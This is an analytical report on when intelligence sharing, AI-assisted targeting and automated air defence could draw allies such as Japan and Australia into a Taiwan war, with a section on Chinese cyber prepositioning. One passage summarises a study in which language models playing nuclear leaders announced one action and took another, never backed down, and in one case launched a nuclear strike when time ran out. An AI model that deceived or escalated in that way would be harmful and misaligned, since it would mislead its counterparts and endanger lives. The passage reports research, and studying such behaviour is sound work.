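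Neutrality law, much of it from two Hague Conventions of 1907, requires a state outside a war to be impartial. Such a state may not give one side money, weapons or tactically useful intelligence, according to Articles of War's *“Strict” versus “Qualified” Neutrality*, though the United States and some others think it may favour the victim of aggression. A breach gives the injured side a legal complaint but does not by itself make the offender a party to the war, as the Congressional Research Service (2022) concluded about American aid to Ukraine. During the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, Kuwait reportedly let Iraqi combat aircraft use its airspace and gave Iraq money and logistical help. Iran fired missiles at Kuwait in 1987, although Wentker (2024) notes in *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law* that no state except Iran considered Kuwait a party.

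Complicity means aiding another state's unlawful act. The Reiss Center on Law and Security (2023) notes that the International Court of Justice regards the rule against complicity as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Milanovic, in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, argues that the rule covers wilful blindness, so a government cannot escape responsibility by declining to find out what its partner is doing. *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (Schmitt, Milanovic and Goodman, 2025) applies the law to American attacks on boats that Washington accused of carrying drugs. Helping Ukraine resist an invasion raises no such problem as long as Ukraine fights lawfully.

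Becoming a party has consequences mainly on the battlefield. The laws of war allow the other side's forces to target the state's soldiers, and duties towards prisoners and civilians apply. But as Wentker stresses, party status does not give the other side a right to go to war with that state. If a state joins the victim of an armed attack in lawful self-defence, the aggressor may not lawfully attack that state. In practice, though, both sides usually claim to be defending themselves.

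### Competing tests for becoming a party

No treaty defines when helping a country at war makes the helper a party to the war. Christopher Greenwood, who later became a judge at the International Court of Justice, thought that providing intelligence never did. *U.S. and Allied Involvement in the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Opinio Juris, 2022) argued that the United States and many NATO allies had already become belligerents by supplying so many weapons and so much intelligence. Most lawyers who have written on Ukraine take a position between these two.

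The International Committee of the Red Cross developed its "support-based approach" for wars against armed groups. A state that intervenes in such a war becomes a party if four conditions hold:

- the conflict already exists
- the state's actions relate to the conduct of hostilities
- the actions support one of the parties
- the state has officially decided to give that support.

The approach distinguishes help that directly affects the enemy's ability to fight from help that only builds up the partner's forces. Tristan Ferraro, a Red Cross lawyer, says direct help includes driving the partner's troops to the front line and giving the partner intelligence that it uses immediately in combat. The Red Cross limited the approach to wars against armed groups, but two of its lawyers later suggested similar reasoning for wars between states.

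Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, adapts that approach to Ukraine in *Are We at War?* (Articles of War, 2022). He considers whether the supporter intends to contribute to specific operations, how much its help benefits them, how integral that help is, and how soon the partner uses it. Providing precise co-ordinates for a strike would make the supporter a party to the war, while providing a general account of Russian forces would not.

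Wentker (2023), in *At war?*, proposes two tests for whether a supporting state has become a party to a war. Its help must be directly linked to harm the enemy suffers, and it must co-ordinate with its partner closely enough to have a role in decisions about the operation. The supporter must know how its partner uses the help, but it need not intend to join the war. According to Marchant (2022), in *Intelligence Sharing and Ukraine*, Milanovic distinguishes between kinds of intelligence and accepts that sharing can at some point make a state a party.

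These tests can give different answers. A government that shares a ship's position for defensive purposes, but knows its partner will probably sink it, may lack the intent that Schmitt requires. Under Wentker's test, that knowledge is enough if the government also has a role in the decision. Schmitt admits that states have not agreed on any test, and Orakhelashvili, in *Legal arguments and political cost*, questions Wentker's criteria altogether.

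### A scale of support

The table applies the two most detailed tests to five kinds of help. Neither Schmitt nor Wentker discusses targets that software nominates, so the answers in the row on those targets extend their criteria to a new case.

| Help | Example | Party on Schmitt's test? | Party on Wentker's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | The size and position of an army | No | No |
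| Warning of attack | Telling a unit to move before a particular missile arrives | Yes, if the help is intended and integral | Yes, if closely co-ordinated |
| Location of a target | A ship's co-ordinates, sent for a strike | Yes | Yes, if the supporter knows the use and shares in decisions |
| Target nominated by software | A shared system marks a ship using several countries' data | Depends on intent and on how much the data mattered | Depends on knowledge and on any role in decisions |
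| Remote help in the strike | Planning the missile's route or guiding it | Yes | Yes |

Both writers treat intelligence that foils a specific attack much like intelligence that enables one, because either can change the outcome of a particular operation. The table's row on warnings may therefore surprise governments that think defensive help is safe. A public warning that an invasion is coming counts only as general intelligence. The table omits sending weapons and training soldiers to use them because neither writer thinks these make a state a party to the war.

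### Ukraine

Jones (2026) recounts in *Out of the Shadows* that Washington published Russia's invasion plans before February 2022 and, once the war began, sent highly sensitive intelligence but no troops. By May 2022 the *New York Times* had reported that the United States had given Ukraine the locations of mobile Russian headquarters. Ukrainian officers combined the locations with intercepted messages and killed several generals. A Pentagon spokesman denied that the United States located senior commanders for Ukraine or took part in its targeting decisions.

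NBC reported that the United States had also helped Ukraine sink the cruiser *Moskva* that April. The Ukrainians asked about a ship, and the Americans identified it and confirmed its location. American officials said they had not known that Ukraine would attack. If that is true, the United States did not become a party under Schmitt's test, because it did not intend to help with that strike. Wentker thought the reports as a whole made "a good case" that the United States met his conditions, though he warned that outsiders could not establish the facts.

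In March 2025 the *New York Times* described closer involvement at an American base in Wiesbaden, Germany, where American and Ukrainian officers ran a joint operation and agreed on priorities for strikes. The Americans called the locations they passed on "points of interest" so that they could deny having supplied targets. The label would make little difference under Wentker's test, which depends on what the Americans knew and did.

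The week-long suspension of American intelligence that same month raises the question of when a state stops being a party. Wentker argues that party status ends once the help falls back below the threshold, for example when it shifts from locating targets to general surveillance. But he would presume that the state remained a party until its conduct had clearly changed, because otherwise it could move in and out of the war from one day to the next. A week's pause during a negotiation would hardly be enough to end party status.

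In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that American intelligence had for months been helping Ukraine attack oil refineries deep inside Russia. Ukraine reportedly chose the targets, while the Americans helped plan the drones' routes, altitude and timing. If this is accurate, the American help belongs in the bottom row of the table. *Co-belligerency*, from the French defence ministry's research institute IRSEM, also counts planning and supervising operations as participation. The help could still be lawful as collective self-defence, but it would be hard to argue that the United States was not a party to the war.

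Russian officials reached that conclusion much earlier. In May 2022 the speaker of the lower house of parliament accused Washington of taking a direct part in military action against Russia. In September 2024 President Putin argued that Ukraine could not fire Western long-range missiles into Russia without NATO satellites and personnel, so allowing such strikes would put NATO countries at war with Russia. Two months later President Biden allowed them. Putin claimed a right to strike military sites in countries that did so, but the new ballistic missile he fired in response hit Dnipro, in Ukraine, and Moscow told Washington about the launch beforehand.

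Russia took some risks with the countries helping Ukraine. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea, and Moscow blamed the release on a malfunction. In March 2023 another fighter hit an American drone, which crashed. Western officials also suspect Russian military intelligence of sending the parcels that caught fire at courier depots in Germany and Britain in July 2024. Each of these acts was deniable or small enough that NATO did not have to respond with force.

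Putin phrased his warnings in legal terms, but he did not act on them as a court might act on a finding. *Moving red lines* suggests reading such arguments as messages from each side about what it will not tolerate. Wentker similarly argues that a claim of party status has no legal effect, but that the accused states will take it into account. A government deciding whether to share a target's location therefore has to predict the adversary's reaction separately from answering the legal question.

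### What AI changes

Wentker's and Schmitt's tests are easiest to apply when one official sends one piece of intelligence to another. Military AI increasingly replaces that exchange with a shared system. The American company Palantir builds the best-known example, the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. It shows satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and reports from units on one map. Recognition software marks likely vehicles, ships and launchers, and the system can suggest weapons to use against them. Officers decide whether to strike. NATO bought a version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations.

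An ally connected to an AI targeting system contributes data continuously. Wentker argues that routine sharing under a standing agreement does not make a state a party to a war, while locating and verifying a target can. The same radar feed can fall into both categories. In peacetime it shows where ships are, and on the first day of a war American officers can use it to aim missiles without any new decision by the allied government. Milanovic's *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations* (2021) describes partners who already give each other access to whole electronic systems as well as individual reports.

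Fused data also makes it hard to say whose contribution mattered. In an invented example, software starts from a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a radar contact is a Chinese destroyer. American satellite data multiplies the odds by 6, Japanese radar by 4 and Australian signals intelligence by 3. If errors in each source are unrelated to errors in the others, the three together raise the odds to 18 to 1.

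| Data used | Confidence that the ship is a destroyer | Nominated at a 90% threshold? | Nominated at a 70% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three countries' | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Without American data | 75% | No | Yes |
| Without Japanese data | 82% | No | Yes |
| Without Australian data | 86% | No | Yes |

If officers require 90% confidence, the software needs all three contributions to nominate the ship. If they accept 70%, each government could truthfully say that the software would have nominated the ship without its help. The answer to Schmitt's question of how integral the help was would therefore depend partly on a setting that American officers chose and could change during a battle.

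Courts and investigators already struggle to assess an ally's part in a strike, although the older cases concern blame for bad strikes by states that were already fighting. During NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999, the German air force put a bridge at Varvarin on a list of possible targets, and American aircraft later bombed it, killing ten civilians. Germany's constitutional court found no breach by German forces, because listing the bridge was only a "temporary and abstract assessment". In 2016 American, British, Danish and Australian aircraft bombed Syrian government forces near Deir ez-Zor by mistake. Marchant relates that investigators found an early misidentification had influenced everyone who later handled the case, over several days and many shift changes.

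A government could use the reasoning in the Varvarin case to argue that supplying data to software that nominates targets is only a preliminary step. That argument is weaker if the strike follows within minutes, because it then involves little of the separate judgment that distanced the German list from the American bombs. Logs of who supplied which data could help an ally learn how its sensors had been used, but only if the ally could read them.

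Switching off a shared feed is also difficult. A government that cuts its link to a fused system in a crisis may lose its own view of approaching missiles. It cannot recall the data it has already sent, and the adversary cannot easily tell that the feed has stopped. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug boats because it thought the American strikes unlawful. Britain could do so because that intelligence concerned one region and one kind of target.

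### Japanese and Australian sensors in a Taiwan war

Suppose the United States is fighting China over Taiwan and Japan has not sent forces. Japan has had a coastal radar on Yonaguni since 2016, and since 2022 Japanese and American analysts have worked together on surveillance data at Yokota air base near Tokyo. Giving the Americans a general picture of Chinese shipping would not make Japan a party to the war under either test, but giving them the position of a particular destroyer for a missile strike probably would.

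Japan's constitutional doctrine has long drawn a similar line, separate from the survival-threatening test for using force. In the 1990s officials told parliament that Japan could share general information with American forces, but that telling them to fire at a target on a given bearing and elevation might be unconstitutional. That distinction is easier to apply to an officer at a radar screen than to a data link, because software could calculate the bearing from the general information. Sensors that guide missile interceptors raise similar problems.

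Australia's most important contribution would probably pass through Pine Gap, the joint satellite station near Alice Springs. During the 2026 war with Iran, Foreign Minister Penny Wong refused to clarify whether the station was involved in American strikes, SBS News reported. Andrew Wilkie, a member of parliament and former intelligence officer, claimed that Australian intelligence was indisputably being used (SBS News' *Former intelligence officer claims Australian data aiding strikes on Iran*).

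Australian policy is that the joint facilities operate with Canberra's "full knowledge and concurrence". Concurrence means that the government approves of what the facilities do in general but does not approve each task individually. The policy reassures voters that Australia controls what happens on its soil, but it also makes it harder for Australia to claim ignorance, one of the few defences Wentker's test allows. Australia could still argue that it has no role in choosing targets.

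An ally might try to limit its help to defence. Britain tried this with its bases in the Iran war, letting American aircraft use them only to strike Iranian weapons that threatened the Gulf states. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubted that pilots would accept sparing weapons aimed at their own forces. Data would be harder to limit than aircraft, because a radar track that warns an American ship of a Chinese destroyer also shows the ship where to aim.

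Whether allies could lawfully share intelligence and targeting data would depend partly on who attacked whom. If China struck American forces first, Japan and Australia could help the United States in collective self-defence at its request. If the Americans fired first to protect Taiwan, the legal case for helping would be harder to make, because few governments recognise Taiwan as a state. Beijing would call the American strike aggression and accuse allies that shared data of complicity.

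### Whether Russia's restraint is a guide

The most reassuring evidence is that Russia did not openly attack NATO countries even after the United States reportedly helped Ukraine kill Russian generals and sink Russia's flagship. Washington behaved similarly when the roles were reversed. In March 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Russia was giving Iran the locations of American warships and aircraft (Defense One, 2026). The White House press secretary did not deny it and said it clearly made no difference to American operations (Good Morning America, 2026). According to a Politico report cited by War on the Rocks, Russia offered to stop helping Iran's targeting if the United States stopped helping Ukraine's, and Washington declined. Both governments seem to have treated targeting intelligence as something to bargain over rather than a reason for war.

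Both, however, were trying to keep a war with another nuclear power from starting. In a Taiwan war, China would already be fighting the United States, so an attack on a Japanese radar would add much less to the danger than a Russian attack on Poland would have. Japan and Australia also have no nuclear weapons of their own, though Washington has promised to protect both.

China would also gain more than Russia by striking the sources of American intelligence. Russia could not have stopped that intelligence without attacking satellites or bases across Europe, and it could absorb losses over years of fighting on land. A Chinese fleet invading Taiwan might succeed or fail within days, and some of the sensors tracking it would be on small islands within easy reach of Chinese missiles. The United States increased its help to Ukraine in steps over more than three years, watching Russia's reaction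 each time, but a Taiwan war would leave little time for that.

Iran's conduct in 2026 shows the risk to countries that host American forces. Within about 48 hours of the first American and Israeli strikes, a drone hit a British base in Cyprus, and attacks reached a French facility in Abu Dhabi and a base with Italian troops in Kuwait, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump’s Iran war widens, forcing reluctant allies to choose*. Their governments said they were not part of the war. But Iran was already under heavy bombardment and had less to lose by widening the conflict than China would.

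China would also have a reason to hold back. Destroying one radar might bring Japan's warships, submarines and long-range missiles into the war, a bad exchange unless Chinese commanders already expected Japan to fight. Australia is safer because fewer Chinese weapons can reach it. But Pine Gap serves American forces around the world, so China might use one of those weapons on it even if it attacked nothing else in Australia.

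## Automated engagement in allied air and missile defence

An ally's radar can help an American missile find its target, and the networks that share this data can also help choose which country's launcher fires at an incoming missile. Software already handles most of the steps between detecting a missile and firing at it, because people are too slow for many of them. A launcher belonging to a country that has not decided to fight might therefore open fire before that country's cabinet has met.

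### From detection to firing

Air and missile defences work through five steps. A person can intervene at each one, though with less effect as time runs out.

| Step | What the system does | How a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A satellite senses the heat of a launch, or a radar picks up an object | Choose where the radars search |
| Track | Software joins radar readings into a path and predicts where it leads | Question or drop a doubtful track |
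| Identify | Software classifies the object by its speed, height, path and reply to a radio challenge | Overrule the classification |
| Assign | Software ranks the threats and matches each one to a launcher | Change the order, or forbid the use of a launcher |
| Fire | The launcher shoots and the interceptor steers towards the target | Approve the shot, or stop an automatic one |

The radio challenge is called "identification friend or foe", and a friendly military aircraft replies with a secret code. An aircraft that does not reply is not necessarily hostile, because an airliner does not have the code and a friendly jet may have a broken transmitter.

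Okinawa is less than 900 km from the Chinese coast, so a missile averaging 3 km a second would reach it in under five minutes. Suppose the warning takes one minute, a reliable track takes another, and the interceptor must leave at least a minute before impact. The crew then has less than two minutes to decide. If 20 missiles arrive together and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, approving them all takes more than three minutes, so the crew has to approve shots in groups or let the system fire unless someone stops it. At the same speed, a missile from mainland China would take nearly 17 minutes to reach Guam, about 3,000 km away, though missiles with that range fly faster. Warships can have much less time, since a supersonic missile flying low may come over the horizon less than a minute before it hits.

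### Pre-delegation and automation

Pre-delegation is authority to fire given in advance to lower commanders or to a machine, under stated conditions. The degree of automation is the number of the five steps that software performs. A government can have either without the other. In 1956 President Eisenhower authorised American commanders to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers without asking him first, when crews did most of the work themselves. Today an officer may hold sole authority to fire while software picks the target, recommends the interceptor and starts a countdown that limits the officer's time to object, perhaps to eight seconds.

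Japan has pre-delegated some of its missile defence decisions. Its law lets the defence minister order the armed forces in advance to destroy ballistic missiles that might fall on Japan, and because of North Korean launches such an order has been in force for years. The order covers American bases in Japan as well as Japanese cities, but not a missile flying towards Guam or an American warship at sea. Before the armed forces could intercept one of those, the cabinet would have to declare a survival-threatening situation. When North Korea threatened to fire missiles towards Guam in August 2017, Defence Minister Itsunori Onodera told parliament that an attack on the island could qualify.

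### Links around Japan and Guam

The United States operates two missile-tracking radars on Japan's western coast, and Japanese and American air-defence staffs work side by side at Yokota air base. Japan's warships use Aegis, an American system that connects a ship's radar, software and missiles. Japan's two newest Aegis destroyers can also use an American network that lets one ship fire at a target only another ship's radar can see. In December 2023 the United States, Japan and South Korea began sharing warnings of North Korean missile launches in real time. As far as the governments have said in public, none of these links lets one country fire another's launchers.

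Guam is American territory, so the United States does not need an ally's permission to defend it. The Pentagon is combining Army and Navy radars and launchers there into one defence system. In a December 2024 test, an interceptor launched from the island intercepted a ballistic missile for the first time. The Army's part of the network lets a launcher use data from any connected radar instead of only its own. An ally could also connect to such a network, and Poland has already bought the Army's system for its own batteries.

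South Korea began building its own Korea Air and Missile Defence system in the 2000s and declined to join a regional American one. North Korean missiles can reach Seoul within minutes on fairly low paths, so Korean planners cared most about short-range interceptors. Governments in Seoul also wanted to avoid offending China or tying their forces to Japan's, and they repeated the policy in the assurances that followed the THAAD boycott. The Korean and American systems were never fully separate, since their batteries defend the same airspace and exchange data. Staying out of the regional system makes it harder for South Korea to track missiles far out at sea, but also makes it less likely that an American computer would draw Korean launchers into a war with China.

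### The airliner and the two jets

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving to attack.

After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, a US Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing along an airline route and sending a civilian code, while crew members in the control room reported that it was descending. The investigators thought that stress and an expectation of attack had led the crew to distort what their screens showed. Captain Will Rogers personally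 gave the order to fire. A nearby frigate with older equipment tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged it harmless.

Later researchers thought the data link between the ships might have contributed. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers. The system automatically kept one, then reused the other for a distant military aircraft that really was descending. If Rogers asked about the airliner by its old number, he may have received accurate information about the military aircraft instead.

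Automation had a larger role in two accidents during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, both involving Patriot, an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Patriot's software had classified the descending jet as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that:

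- the criteria for that classification were too broad, because they covered such missiles in general and not the few Iraq might have
- the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters, because its communications equipment had not arrived
- the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed
- the crew's training had stressed reacting quickly and trusting the system.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed the missile was heading towards them, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

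On 2 April 2003 Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The American investigation found that the Patriot system had misidentified his jet as a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the crew received an order to make the launchers ready and expected a further order before anyone fired. But the system was in automatic mode, which in effect delegated the decision to the machine, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

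In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's record and blamed unreliable identification of friendly aircraft, poor links between batteries and a largely automatic way of operating that was suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If its software had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms, compared with nine real ones. The actual error rate was far lower, but two of Patriot's roughly eleven engagements hit friendly jets. Automation also contributed to the other nine, in which Patriot apparently stopped every missile it engaged.

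Newer equipment has not ended such accidents. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea, but both crew members survived. A Navy investigation released a year later blamed poor training and co-ordination within the group, among other failures. In March 2026, as Iran attacked Kuwait with aircraft, missiles and drones, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, and press reports later said that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired. If those reports are right, automated launchers were not to blame, but the two allies still failed to recognise each other.

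### Firing on another country's behalf

Suppose China fires at American warships east of Taiwan while the Japanese cabinet is still debating whether to fight. A Japanese destroyer is in the best position to intercept the missiles, which its crew can see through the shared network. If it fires to defend the American ships, under rules agreed beforehand or because its system is in automatic mode, Chinese commanders may conclude that Japan has joined the war and attack the destroyer or its home port. Japan would then be at war because of those rules or that setting, even if the United States had done nothing reckless.

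Supporters of linked defences can argue that interception destroys a weapon already fired and does not touch the attacker's territory. It also gives a government more time to decide, because a cabinet whose air bases are intact can consider its options for hours, while one that has just lost hundreds of people will be under pressure to retaliate. Refusing to link defences has risks too, because an ally that sees missiles later has less time to judge them.

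Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 supports this reply. American, British, French and Jordanian forces shot down some of the drones and missiles, and Iran did not retaliate against any of those countries. But Iran had signalled the attack in advance and seemed to want a limited exchange, whereas China would be trying to win a war. Any missiles it fired at an American carrier would be meant to stop the carrier's aircraft from attacking the invasion fleet. By protecting the carrier, Japan would help those aircraft fly, which could make it a party to the war under Schmitt's and Wentker's tests.

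The claim that automated missile defence carries little escalation risk is weakest when the software misidentifies the target. Shooting down a missile kills nobody, but Patriot systems twice mistook a crewed jet for a missile in 2003. A Japanese interceptor that killed a Chinese pilot outside Japanese airspace could by itself turn a crisis into a war, and Beijing would have no reason to believe it was an accident.

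### Two experiments on speed and escalation

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND used a war game to study how automated forces might affect a crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes the game, which was set in a future East Asian conflict involving the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas, with AI and uncrewed systems in wide use. People made each side's decisions and could choose how much freedom to give their machines.

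Players changed those settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones need not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. They ran only one game, with machines whose abilities the designers had imagined, so it shows how such escalation could happen but not how likely it is.

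Earlier experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggested that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people then have less control over whether to carry them out. That loss of control would also make it harder for an ally to stop a shot it did not want.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used language models instead of human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in crises that included tests of an alliance's credibility and fears of a first strike. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and then simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one action and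 take another.

No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the violence at times. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but happened. Crises escalated faster when both sides had reputations for doing what they said. If real governments behaved like this, a coalition that made its threats more believable would not necessarily make war less likely.

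Claude Sonnet 4 won eight of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini 3 Flash won four. In open-ended games, Claude Sonnet 4 won every time and GPT-5.2 never won, but with a time limit Claude Sonnet 4 won only a third of its games and GPT-5.2 won three-quarters. One model that seemed passive without a deadline became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it was losing and time was running out. Software that looks cautious in tests without a deadline may therefore act differently in a crisis.

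Payne's game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. Similarly, if a Japanese interceptor killed a Chinese pilot by accident, only Japan would know it was a mistake.

These results are a poor guide to how an air-defence network would behave. Payne's models played national leaders, whereas a Patriot battery classifies objects by fixed criteria and does not reason about its opponent's intentions. Each overall win rate is based on only 12 games against rivals, so a single game changes it by about eight percentage points. Every game also produced a winner, most by knockout, which may have left less room for the settlements that real governments often prefer. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning.

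### What American policy requires

The US Department of Defense first issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds them, ranks them and times the shot. A Patriot battery is semi-autonomous when its crew approves each target. In automatic mode it is autonomous, and also "operator-supervised" if the crew can still stop it. People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

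The directive's main rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The revision did not change that. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, said it prohibited no particular weapon. But a new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before development and from three before the forces use it, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for urgent military need.

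Much of air and missile defence is exempt from that review. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they select only "materiel" targets. The 2012 version exempted only defences at the base or aboard the ship, and the 2023 version added networked defence, in which the launcher may be somewhere else, as in the system on Guam. The meaning of "materiel" is left to the Pentagon's dictionary, so it is unclear from the directive alone whether a crewed aircraft counts. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and allow appropriate human judgment.

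*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version.

Other documents point towards more automation. In April the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, a stricter standard than the directive sets. The Pentagon has also told AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models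 and took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should also cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because the decision to strike is increasingly made in that software rather than in the missile or drone. This matters even more in a coalition, where such software might choose between American and Japanese launchers. The present directive binds only the Pentagon, refers foreign sales and transfers of these weapons to existing procedures, and has no rule on which country's officer must supervise a launcher aimed with the help of several countries' radars and computers.

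## Cyber access to allied infrastructure and the spread of a Taiwan crisis

American officials believe that Chinese hackers have spent years gaining access to the networks of American ports, power companies and water utilities so that China can disrupt them in a war. If China did the same to an ally during a crisis over Taiwan, that country might suffer blackouts or closed ports before any missile landed on its territory. This would be a case of horizontal escalation, the spread of a conflict to new places, countries or domains. (Vertical escalation means greater violence in the same place.)

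### How a Taiwan crisis could spread

The most direct way for a Taiwan crisis to spread to allies is a Chinese strike on the bases that American forces would use, which players in the CSIS war games usually chose. Stares and Sacks, in *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won’t Be Like the Last*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, expect a war to reach Japan, and most likely the Philippines, almost at once if the United States defends Taiwan. They think this is likely even if those governments try to stay out. Washington might use its bases there without waiting for permission, or China might assume that it would and strike first. American commanders would also want to protect their forces at the first sign of danger, before any leader had decided to fight, and Chinese planners would probably see those precautions as preparation for intervention.

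China could also disrupt an ally's ports, power or telecoms to slow American reinforcements or make the ally's government hesitate. Distance offers little protection, because a hacker can reach Australia or the Netherlands as easily as Okinawa.

Third, a Taiwan crisis could set off a second crisis or grow out of one. South Koreans fear that Pyongyang would exploit a war over Taiwan. Stares and Sacks add that if fighting resumed in Korea, Beijing might press Taiwan while American forces were busy, or open a new front to save North Korea from defeat. A clash between China and the Philippines in the South China Sea could lead China to seize Itu Aba, the largest natural feature in the Spratly Islands, which Taiwan holds. The United States might also widen the war, for example by attacking China's base in Djibouti to draw Chinese forces away from the strait. Nobody has put reliable probabilities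 on these scenarios, but they mean that an ally could enter a Taiwan war through its own dispute with China, without Washington drawing it in.

### What governments attributed to Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom publicly accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of breaking into American infrastructure networks. Microsoft said the group, which it calls Volt Typhoon, had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted Guam, according to TRT World's *US, allies, Microsoft allege attacks by China-backed cyber actor*. The company judged with moderate confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to cut communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

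In February 2024, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, went further. It confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the American mainland and in territories including Guam. In some networks the hackers had kept their access for at least five years. The agencies had high confidence that the aim was cyber prepositioning, meaning hidden access gained in peacetime for disruption in war. The hackers mostly took passwords and learned how the networks worked, whereas spies normally collect information. They then stayed quiet, returning occasionally to check that they could still get in. In one confirmed case they had reached a control system, a computer that runs physical equipment.

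A December 2023 *Washington Post* report, retold in Ziare.com's *Armata cibernetică a Chinei invadează infrastructura-cheie din SUA*, counted about two dozen victims of Chinese intrusions over the previous year. They included a water utility in Hawaii, a large West Coast port and some electricity companies outside the United States. No intrusion had caused an outage. Brandon Wales, then a senior CISA official, said the Chinese military wanted either to stop the United States from sending forces to Asia or to cause chaos there that would affect American decisions in a crisis. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, stressed the second aim, saying the panic was meant to weaken the American will to resist, according to the Slovenian newspaper *Slovenske novice*.

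The campaign continued after it was exposed. The FBI broke up one network of hijacked routers in December 2023, but in October 2026 researchers at Lumen, an American telecoms company, reported that the group had been using another for about three years. Most of its targets were American government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, with a heavy focus on Hawaii, California and Texas, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). Lumen's researchers warned against treating their findings as a full count. As an American carrier, Lumen probably also sees less activity on networks in Japan or Australia than on American ones.

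### The denials and the Geneva meeting

Beijing denies all this, and has blamed Volt Typhoon on a criminal group and accused Washington of making up the story. When Australia's spy chief repeated the charge in November 2025, China's foreign ministry lodged a formal protest and, according to heise online's *Australia*, called the charge "unfounded" and "politically motivated".

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked cyber intrusions at American ports, airports and water utilities to growing American support for Taiwan. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, thought an official would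 say such a thing only on instructions from the top of Xi's government, according to WLS-AM's *China admits conducting cyberattacks against US* (2025).

The account depends on unnamed Americans interpreting a hint, so it is weaker evidence than the technical findings. If they understood it correctly, Beijing was using its access to warn Washington off Taiwan. No government has reported a similar warning to an ally.

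### Intrusions in allied countries

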